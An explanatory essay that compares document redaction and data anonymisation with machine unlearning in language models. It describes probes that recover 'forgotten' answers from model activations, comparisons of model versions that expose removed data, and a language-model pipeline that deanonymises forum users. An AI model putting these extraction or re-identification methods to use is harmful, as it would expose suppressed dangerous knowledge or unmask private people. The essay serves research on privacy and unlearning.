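# Replacing versus removing dangerous content in model outputs and internals

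## What it means to hide, replace or remove information

Someone who wants to share material that contains dangerous or private information can replace that information with something harmless or remove it. Archives and hospitals have long had to make this choice for documents. Developers of AI models now make it for knowledge that a model learned in training and that could help a user do serious harm. The results often look the same, but they may differ greatly in how much a determined person can still recover.

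A clerk has to release a clinic's file without revealing the diagnosis in the line "Anna Weber came in on 4 March with tuberculosis." The clerk can cover the last word with a black bar, replace it with "asthma", or delete it. Each method hides the diagnosis from a casual reader, but a more careful one may still find it. The word may still be in the file underneath the bar. If the clerk wrote "asthma" for every tuberculosis patient and for nobody else, "asthma" now means tuberculosis. Deleting the word achieves little if the next line names a drug that doctors prescribe almost only for tuberculosis.

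*Removal* means changing a document, dataset or model so that it no longer contains any of the information. *Suppression* makes the information harder to extract but leaves it in place. A *surrogate* is the harmless item that replaces a sensitive one, and the *surrogate mapping* is the rule that assigns a surrogate to each original. *Residual information* is whatever an observer can still learn about the original after the change.

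### A test for removal

The test for whether information has been removed is whether the result would look different if the secret had been different. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) apply this test to a language model and the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Suppose the answer had been 1949, that year had appeared throughout the training text, and the developers had then trained the model and applied their method for making it forget. If the resulting model would be predictably different, beyond chance differences between training runs, the method has left information about the date in the model.

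Write S for the secret and T for the result, meaning whatever the observer gets to see. Removal then requires

I(S; T) = 0,

where I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity tells about another. It equals H(S) − H(S|T): the observer's uncertainty about the secret beforehand, less the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) reads the difference as the adversary's gain from the observation. The idea is older than language models. Computer security has a requirement known as non-interference, under which secret inputs must make no difference to what an outsider sees, and *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes it as the case where the flow of information is zero.

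The formula defines removal, but researchers cannot practically use it to measure the removal of a real fact from a large model, because they would have to train the model again on an altered history. They have to estimate the quantity indirectly, for instance by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts to see whether others come back.

Nothing computed from T alone can carry more information about S than T does (the data processing inequality). A result that passes the test therefore stays safe under any later analysis of that result alone. A reversible mapping, however, loses no information, because anyone who can reverse it can recover the original.

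Encryption is the standard example of hiding information without removing it. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out that a plain text and the same text encrypted with a public key have identical mutual information with anything one might want to predict. Someone with unlimited computing power could get from either version to the other, but in practice the encrypted one is useless to nearly everybody. The paper therefore defines *usable* information, which depends on the family V of prediction methods available to the observer. It measures how much better the best method in V predicts the secret with the data than without it. Decryption raises usable information from about zero. As *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

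Suppression reduces the information a limited observer can use but leaves the mutual information unchanged. It can still be strong, and a good cipher is an example. But cryptographers have spent decades studying what it would take to break a cipher, and a developer who has trained a model not to talk about something rarely has comparable grounds for confidence that the suppression will hold.

### What different stand-ins leave behind

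Suppose the diagnosis is one of four, all equally likely. The secret then contains 2 bits of information, and an observer with no other information guesses it correctly a quarter of the time. Suppose also that the observer knows the clerk's rule or can work it out.

| Surrogate mapping | Residual information | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each diagnosis has its own stand-in | 2 bits | 100% |
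| Two diagnoses share each stand-in | 1 bit | 50% |
| The stand-in is one of the three wrong diagnoses, picked at random | about 0.42 bits | 33% |
| Every diagnosis gets the same stand-in | 0 bits | 25% |

As the third row shows, a replacement detail that is always false rules out one possibility, which matters more when there are fewer possibilities. The World Health Organization example has only two candidate years, so if a rule always gives the wrong one, a reader who knows the rule can infer the right one, and the full bit of information remains.

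If the clerk picks a one-to-one rule at random and keeps it secret, an observer learns nothing from a single stand-in. With two stand-ins, the observer can see whether two patients have the same illness, which in the four-value case is about 0.81 bits for the pair. More records allow more such comparisons. Anyone who learns one patient's diagnosis from another source can then identify everyone who shares it.

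Even a constant replacement can leak information if it is used only where there is something to hide. Suppose 1 percent of the items in a collection are dangerous, and each of these, and nothing else, is given the same recognisable replacement. The replacement reveals nothing about what a dangerous item contained, but it does reveal which items were dangerous. The leak is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits per item. This figure looks negligible because mutual information is an average over all items, and most are harmless, as the observer expected. For each marked item, however, the observer goes from a 1 percent suspicion that it was dangerous to certainty. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls this averaging the essential problem with mutual information as a measure of leakage.

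The surrounding text sets a limit of its own. If C is the context that stays in place, the observer's total information is

I(S; C, T) = I(S; C) + I(S; T | C).

The clerk's treatment of the sensitive word affects only the second term. If the rest of the file already rules out two of the four diagnoses, the observer learns 1 bit from it whether the clerk replaces the word or deletes it. Reducing the leak below that amount requires changing the rest of the file as well, which means losing material that somebody presumably wanted to keep.

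Language models are good at inferring missing information from context. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), researchers gave models passages that helped them answer factual questions, then masked every occurrence of the answer. Most of the remaining benefit came from passages where a model could reconstruct the answer from the surrounding words. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found something similar in training data. After further training only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, a model could name the city as Paris. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing only facts that are practically impossible to guess. This is reasonable for judging a method, but many of the facts a developer would want to remove are easier to guess.

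### Inside a model

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it computes. If the model contains a fact, such as the founding year of the World Health Organization, that fact is spread across many weights and can't simply be looked up as it could be in a document. When a user types a question, the model uses its weights to compute further numbers, layer by layer, until the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, exist only while the model processes that input.

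Researchers test whether activations carry some fact by training a *probe*, usually a small classifier, to predict the fact from them. *Unlearning* is the usual name for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. The material it should lose is the *forget set*, and the material it should keep is the *retain set*.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's activations can encode a secret even when its outputs reveal nothing about it. The last step in a language model multiplies the final activations by a matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. So if the activations encode the secret along a direction in which the matrix raises every score equally, the secret has no effect on the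 output. The theorem shows that the information about the secret in the output is at most ε² Var(μ), where μ is the average position along that direction for each value of the secret and ε measures how unevenly the matrix raises the scores. The information in the activations is at least ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²), where N(μ) measures how widely those averages spread and τ² is the size of the random noise around them. Only the first bound depends on ε, so a developer can reduce it to zero without lowering the second.

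Experiments suggest that this does happen in practice. Reisizadeh and colleagues took models that had gone through several unlearning methods, trained a probe on each layer with 80 percent of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. Their probe was stronger than the usual classifier because it could write out an answer in free text. On three benchmarks, it recovered substantial material that the models no longer produced. For example, when asked what year a television host had given a party for Elton John, one treated model answered 2004, while the probe, reading a slightly earlier layer, gave the correct answer of 2005.

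A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it reads activations, and the weights may hold more than the activations show on a given input. Deeb and Roger cite a method that scrambles activations on hazardous questions. Probes on the treated models scored poorly, but people could still extract the knowledge with hand-written prompts.

### Who is looking

Since T stands for whatever the observer sees, the same treated model can pass the test for one person and fail it for another. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) bases a ranking on this. The lowest level, behavioural suppression, holds against people who only see the model's outputs under ordinary conditions. The highest, true forgetting, would hold against everyone, including people with full access to the model's internals. The survey describes this as an open challenge for large language models.

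Most users of a commercial chatbot see only its outputs. Someone who has the weights can also read activations, train the model further, or run it without the company's filters. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone may download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such a release is irreversible, so a developer who later discovers that dangerous knowledge was only suppressed cannot recall the copies.

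The data processing inequality covers only what people can compute from the result alone, not what they can compute by combining it with outside data. Two pieces of data that each reveal nothing can reveal everything together, as an encrypted message and its secret key do. With a language model, a user who already has part of the removed material can paste it into the prompt and have the model reason about it.

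Removing data from a model can expose that data to someone who kept the earlier version. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that comparing a model before and after it was retrained without certain data revealed more of that data than the old model did alone, even though the retrained model was never trained on it. In one test, the share of passages recovered in full rose from about 10 to 22 percent. As with a recognisable stand-in, the difference between the two versions probably indicates what someone wanted removed. Researchers disagree about how often an attacker has both versions. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that the operator takes the old model offline as soon as the new one is ready, so it studies attackers who have only the new one. That seems reasonable for a model behind a company's interface, though Wu and colleagues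 note that an attacker may have saved the old model's output probabilities. The assumption fails for downloadable models, because users routinely keep old copies.

### What people call "unlearning"

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the confusion in this field to a change of purpose. Unlearning research developed around European privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and it aimed to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. Unlearning for generative models also aims to keep certain content out of their outputs. The paper calls the first aim removal and the second suppression, and argues that neither can substitute for the other.

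Removal, in their sense, means removing items from a training dataset. The surest method is to delete the items and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive for large models. This is narrower than removing the information, because the model may still get the same information in other ways. Even if developers delete every document containing a particular phone number, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still produce that number. Their most telling example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, from Disney World for example, and the model can draw something that looks very much like Mickey Mouse.

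Deleting more does not obviously solve this. To make sure a model cannot produce Spiderman, developers might have to delete its knowledge of comic books, spiders and the human figure. Similarly, a model can work out formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, which few people would want it to lose. Suppression has a different problem, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise him, so the system as a whole retains what its developers wanted it not to show.

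Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to how the word "unlearning" is used. On their definition, a method counts as machine unlearning only if the model it produces is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a *reference model* trained without the data in a precisely specified forget set. They argue that most of what the literature on language models calls unlearning has a different aim. Some methods lower the probability of particular answers, scramble the activations, overwrite the answer with a different one or train the model to say that it does not know. Others leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's inputs or outputs. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) supports their point, since it lists suppression and refusal among the mainstream kinds of unlearning.

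They object to the evidence as well as the vocabulary. Many benchmarks count a method as successful when the model fails to give the original answer, so a model that refuses every question scores perfectly. A reference model would often get some of the answers partly right, so a perfect score suggests that the two models differ. These benchmarks also fail to detect skills learned from the training data. If a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning that it had no right to use, the model may later decline to repeat any of those solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them.

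Yoon and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that it is enough for a model not to answer when the only concern is what users can see. They largely accept this, provided that nobody describes the result as deletion. Another is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. They reply that researchers should then name the best available substitute or claim less. Both answers seem right, but the word "unlearning" is probably too widely used to withdraw. Yoon and colleagues consider qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" a reasonable compromise if authors tie them to explicit guarantees.

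Their standard still differs from the test for removal. If a fact also appears in documents outside the forget set, the reference model will have learned it from those, and Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model may still answer questions about it. A person who asked for the deletion of one record may be entitled to no more than that. But this standard does not help a developer worried about a dangerous procedure, because an attacker can use the procedure whichever document the model learned it from.

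## Redacted documents and how covered text comes back

Redacting a document means hiding parts of it before releasing the rest. Clerks once used black markers or scissors and now mostly use software. Readers may be able to recover the hidden text, or learn something about it, in four ways. The text may still be in the file under a black bar, the gap may reveal how long it was, another copy of the document may show it, or the surrounding words may be enough to work it out.

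### Text that stays under the bar

PDF, a common format for official documents, stores a page as a list of drawing instructions. One instruction places a string of characters at a set position and in a set font, and another paints a filled rectangle. If a clerk draws a black rectangle over the word "tuberculosis", the software adds the rectangle instruction after the text instruction. The viewer carries out both, so the screen shows a black bar, but the word is still in the file. Anyone who selects and copies that part of the page gets the word, because copying takes the text and ignores anything drawn over it.

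A scanned PDF page is a picture, but software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search it. Blacking out only the picture leaves that text in the file. PDF software can also save an edit by adding it to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier version in place.

Failures of this kind go back at least twenty years. In May 2005, the US military released its report on the death of Nicola Calipari, an Italian agent, at an American checkpoint in Iraq. Passages were blacked out, but readers soon recovered them by copying them into a word processor. Lawyers for the telephone company AT&T made the same mistake in a 2006 court brief about wiretapping. Redaction on paper can fail too. Kaur (2025) recalls in *‘Redact’ resurfaces with the Epstein files* that Sony disclosed confidential information about its PlayStation business in 2023 because someone had redacted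 documents with a black marker pen.

Redaction software is partly to blame. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023) tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the text in the file. They also searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found more than 6,000 names that anyone could still copy from under a black box.

### The Epstein files

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice began publishing its records on the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. Within days, social media users found they could copy text from under some of the black bars, and many people concluded that the department had botched its redactions.

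Cohen, in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, reported for CNN that the faulty redaction came from the attorney general's office of the US Virgin Islands, which had sued Epstein's estate. The office filed the document in February 2021, and it became an exhibit in a related case in March 2022. When the Justice Department later posted the entire case docket, including the faulty file, the covered text had already been available on a public docket for almost five years.

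The department's own new material was a separate set of 4,085 PDFs, published on 19 December as datasets 01 to 07. Wyatt (2025) examined it for the PDF Association, an industry body, in *A case study in PDF forensics*. In the files he sampled, the department had turned the pages into images and painted the black boxes into those images, so there was nothing underneath to copy. He concluded that the department had redacted these datasets correctly and that several news reports had confused them with older releases. Every page of the new set has a serial number beginning with "EFTA", which distinguishes it from the older releases.

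Wyatt ran automated checks on all the files but inspected the redactions only in a small random sample, and he warned that there could be exceptions. He also found that many of the files contained a block of data, invisible to ordinary PDF software, that named the programs the department had used. The block was harmless, but it remained after a process meant to strip out such data.

His conclusion does not extend to the much larger release of 30 January 2026, which ran to more than three million pages. In *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) reported that readers could reveal some of that release's hidden text by double-clicking. The department blamed "technical or human error" and withdrew several thousand documents.

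### What the width of a gap reveals

Deleting the text from the file prevents copying, but most redaction tools leave a blank of exactly the same width so that the rest of the line stays where it was. In Times New Roman, "tuberculosis" is about 1.7 times as wide as "asthma". A reader who knows the diagnosis is one of the two can tell which from the width of the blank.

Suppose the missing word is one of 1,000 equally likely names. The observer starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 1,000). If only 20 of the names fit the gap, about 4.3 bits remain (log₂ 20). The gap has leaked about 5.6 bits and raised the chance of guessing the name from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

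The average leak is easy to calculate, because the name completely determines the width. With S for the name and T for the width of the gap,

I(S; T) = H(T) − H(T|S) = H(T).

If the 1,000 names fall into 50 different widths with 20 names each, H(T) is log₂ 50, which is again about 5.6 bits. Real names don't divide so evenly, and a name with a unique width leaks all 10 bits even if the average leak is low.

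Bland and colleagues found a subtler leak in PDFs saved from Microsoft Word. Word's measurements of letters differ slightly from those in the PDF. Word adds up the differences from left to right along each line and, whenever the total passes a threshold, shifts a letter slightly to compensate. In 12-point type these shifts come in steps of about 0.004 millimetres, too small to see. The position of the letters after a name therefore depends partly on the letters in the name. Several redaction tools delete the name but leave every later letter where it was.

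To measure the leak, Bland and colleagues took lines from *New York Times* articles, inserted surnames from a list of about 150,000, and recorded what each redacted PDF would still show. They weighted each surname by its frequency on the voter rolls of three US states, so an observer starts with 13.1 bits of uncertainty about the surname.

| Font and origin of the PDF (10-point type) | Bits leaked, out of 13.1 | Chance that the best guess is right |
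|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Calibri leaks more because its letters vary more in width. In Courier, where all characters are equally wide, the gap shows only the number of letters, which gives 2.7 bits of information. Even correctly redacted documents can leak this much. Wyatt pointed out that in Epstein files set in Courier, readers can count the missing letters by comparing the lines above and below.

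These percentages assume that the missing word is a surname on the list, and real documents were harder. Bland and colleagues tried 769 redacted names in records released under the US Freedom of Information Act and in reports by government inspectors, using a list of about 7 million possible names. No name on the list fitted 421 of the redactions. The researchers describe the other 348 as broken, but they narrowed only three of those to a single candidate. The median number of candidates left was 494 for the freedom-of-information records and 1,081 for the inspectors' reports. When the true name is missing from the list, the method can return a set of wrong ones, so the researchers advise treating it as a way to rule names out.

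The method works much better with a short list of candidates. The researchers tested nine redactions of countries, nationalities and an acronym in a collection of historical security documents, and found a unique match for five. So a politician's name, or a name from a small office, is at much greater risk of being recovered than a stranger's.

Turning the page into an image helps, because it rounds positions to whole pixels. In a test on ten lines from court documents, it cut the leak from about 11 bits to about 8 at an ordinary scanning resolution, though the researchers think the true figure may be higher. The safest method, which the US National Security Agency recommends, is to replace the sensitive word in the original document with something meaningless, such as "REDACTED", before making the PDF. Every gap then has the same width, so H(T) is zero, and Word never processes the letters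 of the name. In this case a constant surrogate leaks less than a deletion, but it changes the layout of the released document, which courts and agencies may not allow.

### Blurred and pixelated text

People who post screenshots online often blur or pixelate names instead of covering them. Pixelation divides the picture into squares and gives each one the average colour of its pixels. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Both destroy detail, so nobody can simply reverse them.

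But Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, showed that pictures of text often keep enough detail for the text to be recovered, because there are few possible letters and they follow one another in predictable ways. The researchers trained a statistical model on 10,000 pixelated English sentences whose text was known. It learned which patterns of squares correspond to which letters and which letters tend to follow which. They then tested it on 5,000 new sentences.

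Each attempt's score depends on how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or change to get the original back. A perfect copy scores 100 percent, and a reader can understand most sentences that score 70 or above. With squares as large as the type size, the model averaged between 91 and 96 percent across four fonts. Larger squares lowered scores more for random account numbers than for sentences, because the digits follow no pattern the model could use to fill in what the picture had lost. On blurred 24-point text, the model could still reach 70 percent at a blur radius of 45 pixels, well beyond the point where people can read it.

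The attacker must know the font, the type size and the exact position of the grid, and accuracy dropped quickly when the assumed position was off by a pixel or so. An attacker can often identify the font from visible text nearby, but finding the grid position took the researchers a lot of trial and error. They report recovering the text from every real image they examined. They did not publish those images because the people who posted them had meant to hide the text, so readers cannot judge how difficult the images were. The study used a simple model from 2016, and current systems can probably recover more.

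Hill and colleagues recommend covering the text with a solid bar or, if the original document is available, replacing the text with a placeholder. A bar still shows the length of what it covers, which a placeholder of fixed length also hides.

### Other copies and surrounding text

Even a perfect redaction fails if the same text is visible elsewhere. In the January release of the Epstein files, Associated Press journalists found names that the department had blacked out in one copy of a document but left visible in another. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found one slide presentation that appeared six times, with different parts hidden each time. Someone with all six copies can read everything except what is blacked out in every copy, so each extra copy can only weaken the protection.

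The second copy may also be in the same document. DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster, describes a transcript in which the department hid a survivor's name on every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Bland and colleagues mention that the index of an interview with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell revealed redacted information, as did the PDF bookmarks in a vaccine contract between AstraZeneca and the European Union.

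Even a low error rate affects many pages in a release of this size. The department told NPR that 0.1 percent of the released pages had turned out to identify victims. Fowler and Diaz point out that this would still be more than 3,000 pages.

Withdrawing a file does not retrieve the copies people have already made. DW found that the department had taken down more than 500,000 files within about two weeks of the January release, but a public archiving project had saved them. By comparing the archive with the later website, the journalists could also identify files that the department had redacted further. When a publisher corrects a file in public, anyone with the old version can compare the two and see what the publisher wanted to hide. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in language models when they compared a model before and after retraining.

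Finally, the rest of the document may narrow down the possibilities. In a sample of 100 redactions, Bland and colleagues could tell from the surrounding text that 52 covered personal names. A "Ms." before the gap rules out most men. Such clues help most when combined with the width of the gap. In the earlier example, the width left 20 of 1,000 names. Suppose the document also shows that the person belongs to a team of ten, whose names are a random selection from the 1,000. There is then about an 84 percent chance that nobody else on the team has a name that fits, although either clue alone would have left several candidates. People can identify patients and customers in "anonymous" data by combining clues in much the same way.

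### How far the comparison with models goes

Filtering a model's answers, or training it to refuse certain questions, is much like covering text in a document with a black rectangle, which leaves the text underneath. Reisizadeh and colleagues in effect copied the covered text when they read correct answers from the activations of models that no longer gave those answers.

Second copies are probably a bigger problem for models than for documents, since many training texts may contain the same fact and old versions of a downloadable model stay in circulation. Context also matters more, because a capable model can infer the missing content for its user, while someone reading a redacted file has to infer it alone.

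The shape of a gap in a redacted document has only a loose equivalent in model outputs, because a refusal has no width to measure. If a model answers freely on a subject but becomes vague at one point, a user can guess where the developer intervened. This usually reveals much less about the missing content than the width of a gap reveals about a name.

The comparison does not extend to checking the result. A specialist can confirm that a word is gone from a PDF by searching all the known places where the file can store text, though the leftover data in the Epstein files shows that this takes care. A model has no known place where it stores a given fact, so an auditor has to try to extract the fact, and if that fails, a better attempt might still have worked.

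The best remedy for a document is to replace the word in the original and make a new PDF, which a clerk can do in minutes. To do the same for a model, a developer has to change the training text and train the model again, which is much more expensive.

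## Pseudonyms and the re-identification of "anonymous" data

A hospital that shares patient records with researchers cannot remove everything that might identify a patient, because the researchers need most of that information. It usually replaces each name with a *pseudonym*, a code that stands for the same person wherever it appears, and leaves the rest unchanged. *Re-identification* means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. Outsiders have done this to supposedly anonymous data since the 1990s, mostly with information that anyone could buy or look up.

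### Why a code is not enough

Suppose the clinic releases its records with "patient 5071" in place of Anna Weber's name. The code reveals nothing by itself, but it appears on all her visits, prescriptions and test results, so a reader can assemble them into one medical history. Researchers often need such a history, for instance to see whether a treatment worked. But a neighbour who drove her to the clinic on 4 March and recognises that visit can then read about all the others.

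A reader who can't identify the patient from any single entry may still be able to do so by combining several. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 33 bits of information are enough to pick out one person (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). A fact that is true of one person in N gives log₂ N bits. If the records show that the patient is a woman (1 bit), lives in a particular town of 8,000 people (20 bits) and has her birthday on 9 June (8.5 bits), about 11 people in the world fit. Her year of birth adds about 6 bits, which usually leaves only her. The bits add up like this only if the facts are independent; a postcode, for example, adds little if the reader already knows the town.

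### Four releases that failed

In the mid-1990s, the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 people. The agency removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for 20 dollars. It listed the same three details next to people's names. She looked up the state's governor, William Weld, who lived in Cambridge. Six people on the roll shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only he lived in his ZIP code, so she could identify his hospital records.

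Sweeney later estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with newer census data and put the share at 63 percent. The share depends mostly on how many people live in a postcode area. If births are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and date of birth. Someone in an area of 10,000 people then has about an 84 percent chance of being the only person there with their combination. In an area of 40,000, the chance is about 50 percent.

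The match with Weld was also less certain than it looked. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out in 2012 that the voter roll left out a large part of the city's population, so an unregistered man could have had the same details. Newspapers had reported Weld's hospital stay, so Sweeney could confirm the match in a way that would not be possible for most patients.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each username. Two *New York Times* reporters picked one number and read its searches. The user had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for houses sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the same surname. The reporters soon found a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed the searches were hers. She had typed the identifying details into the search box herself, so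 the reporters did not need a second database that contained them. AOL withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it.

Film ratings can also identify people, though they seem harmless compared with search terms. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix released ratings by about 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knows a little about a subscriber's viewing can usually find that subscriber's record. The method scores every record by how well it matches what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It names a match only if the best score is well above the second best, and otherwise gives no answer.

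Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were entirely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Narayanan and Shmatikov then took a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on the Internet Movie Database and found two of them in the Netflix data. The two Netflix records showed many more films than their owners had rated publicly, including some that hinted at political views. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but each scored so far above the next-best candidate that chance is an unlikely explanation.

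The New York taxi records were re-identified in a simpler way. In 2014 the city released data on about 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom-of-information request. It had replaced the number of each taxi and each driver's licence with a *hash*, a string of characters that a public formula computes from the original. Nobody can practically run such a formula backwards, but taxi numbers follow a few fixed patterns, so only about 22 million are possible. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan computed the hash of every possible number in a couple of minutes, then used the resulting list to look up the taxi number behind each released hash.

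The hashes were in effect a reversible surrogate mapping. Random codes would have stopped Pandurangan but would not have protected the passengers, who had no codes. Anthony Tockar, an analyst, selected trips that began outside a strip club at night and looked at where they ended. In some cases, the exact coordinates pointed to a single house. De Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the users in a mobile phone dataset.

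### Making people look alike

Sweeney proposed *k-anonymity* to address this problem. The publisher decides which details an outsider might know, such as postcode, date of birth and sex. It then makes them coarser, or deletes some, until at least k people share every combination in the data. With k = 5, an outsider who knows all these details about Anna Weber finds at least five matching records and cannot tell which is hers.

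The outsider may not need to know which record is hers. If four of the five matching patients have tuberculosis, the outsider can conclude with 80 percent confidence that she has it, and if all five have it, the outsider can be certain. The rule hides which record belongs to a person, but all the matching records often share the secret. The same leak can occur when a publisher releases only counts. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes a table that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the data, may still be able to infer the diagnosis.

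Combining separate releases can also reveal what each one hides. If two hospitals each hide the same patient in a group of five, and only one diagnosis occurs in both groups, an outsider who knows that the patient visited both hospitals can infer the patient's diagnosis.

K-anonymity also depends on the publisher's guess about what outsiders know. This is manageable for a table with three identifying columns. In the Netflix data, however, a subscriber's colleague might know about any of their ratings, and hardly any two subscribers have similar histories. Putting subscribers into groups with identical records would mean deleting most of the ratings, which would defeat the purpose of releasing the data. Publishers can also change details at random or replace them with realistic false ones, which works better for some kinds of data.

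### Re-identification by language model

The Netflix attack needed ratings already arranged in a table. Ordinary writing was hard to match this way, and people who posted under a pseudonym could count on nobody having the time to read everything they had written. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models had changed this.

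Researchers can't check a match without knowing who the person is, so the team mostly used people who had identified themselves rather than people who were really anonymous. One test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own page on the professional network LinkedIn. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. A second program, a language model that could search the web on its own, then tried to identify each person.

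It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. *Recall* is the share of the people sought whom the attacker identifies correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67 percent. *Precision* is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, here 226 of 251, or 90 percent. An attacker can raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers recall. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

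The same program did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72 percent precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 90 percent precision. The career discussions contained fewer details that set one software engineer apart from another.

One test used people who had not identified themselves. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect their privacy. Lermen and colleagues ran their program on the interviews of 33 scientists who had described their past research. They believe it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had to judge these matches by hand, so the numbers are less certain than those for Hacker News.

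For larger tests, the team built a system with four stages. First, a language model extracts details that might help identify the writer, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby. A search then compares this summary with those of all the candidates and keeps the most similar. A stronger model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. Finally, the system estimates the probability that each match is correct, so the attacker can decide how certain a match must be before naming anyone. For comparison, the team adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method to the same data.

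| Task | People sought | Candidates | Recall, earlier method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match Reddit users across film forums, from film opinions alone | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' posts before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

These figures are for 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, recall reached up to 68 percent, while the earlier method stayed near zero. Recall varied greatly with the task. For the LinkedIn members, it was 68 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55 percent with 89,000, but in the film forums it was only 8.5 percent. In the forums, recall rose steeply with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places, from 3 percent for one film to 48 percent for ten or more. Each shared film adds a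 few bits of identifying information, as each detail in Anna Weber's records does.

The tests probably overstate how many people an attacker would find in practice. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, and two halves of one person's posts resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both points but argue that precision should hold up better in real attacks, since a cautious attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about strangers.

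That argument holds only if the person sought is among the candidates, as everyone was in the tests above. A real attacker often cannot know this. If π is the share of the people sought who do have a match,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here TPR is recall, FMR is the share of people with a match for whom the attacker names someone else, and FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names anyone. When π is small, the last term dominates, and even rare false alarms outnumber the correct matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that a version of their system would still find about 9 percent of the matchable people at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This would require an FPIR of about one in a million. They tested 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate, so the 9 percent figure is best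 treated as a conjecture.

### Were the failures just bad anonymisation?

Many specialists in health data think the famous cases prove less than people suppose. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) found 14 published attacks, which re-identified about a quarter of the records on average. Most were small, and only two used data that had been de-identified according to an existing standard. The one of those two that involved health data re-identified 0.013 percent of the records.

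All four older cases fit this objection. US health privacy rules now offer publishers a list of 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including full dates of birth and all but the first three digits of a postcode. Removing these from the hospital file would have prevented Sweeney from matching it with the voter roll. AOL and Netflix followed no comparable standard, and the taxi authority used a method that a competent reviewer would have rejected.

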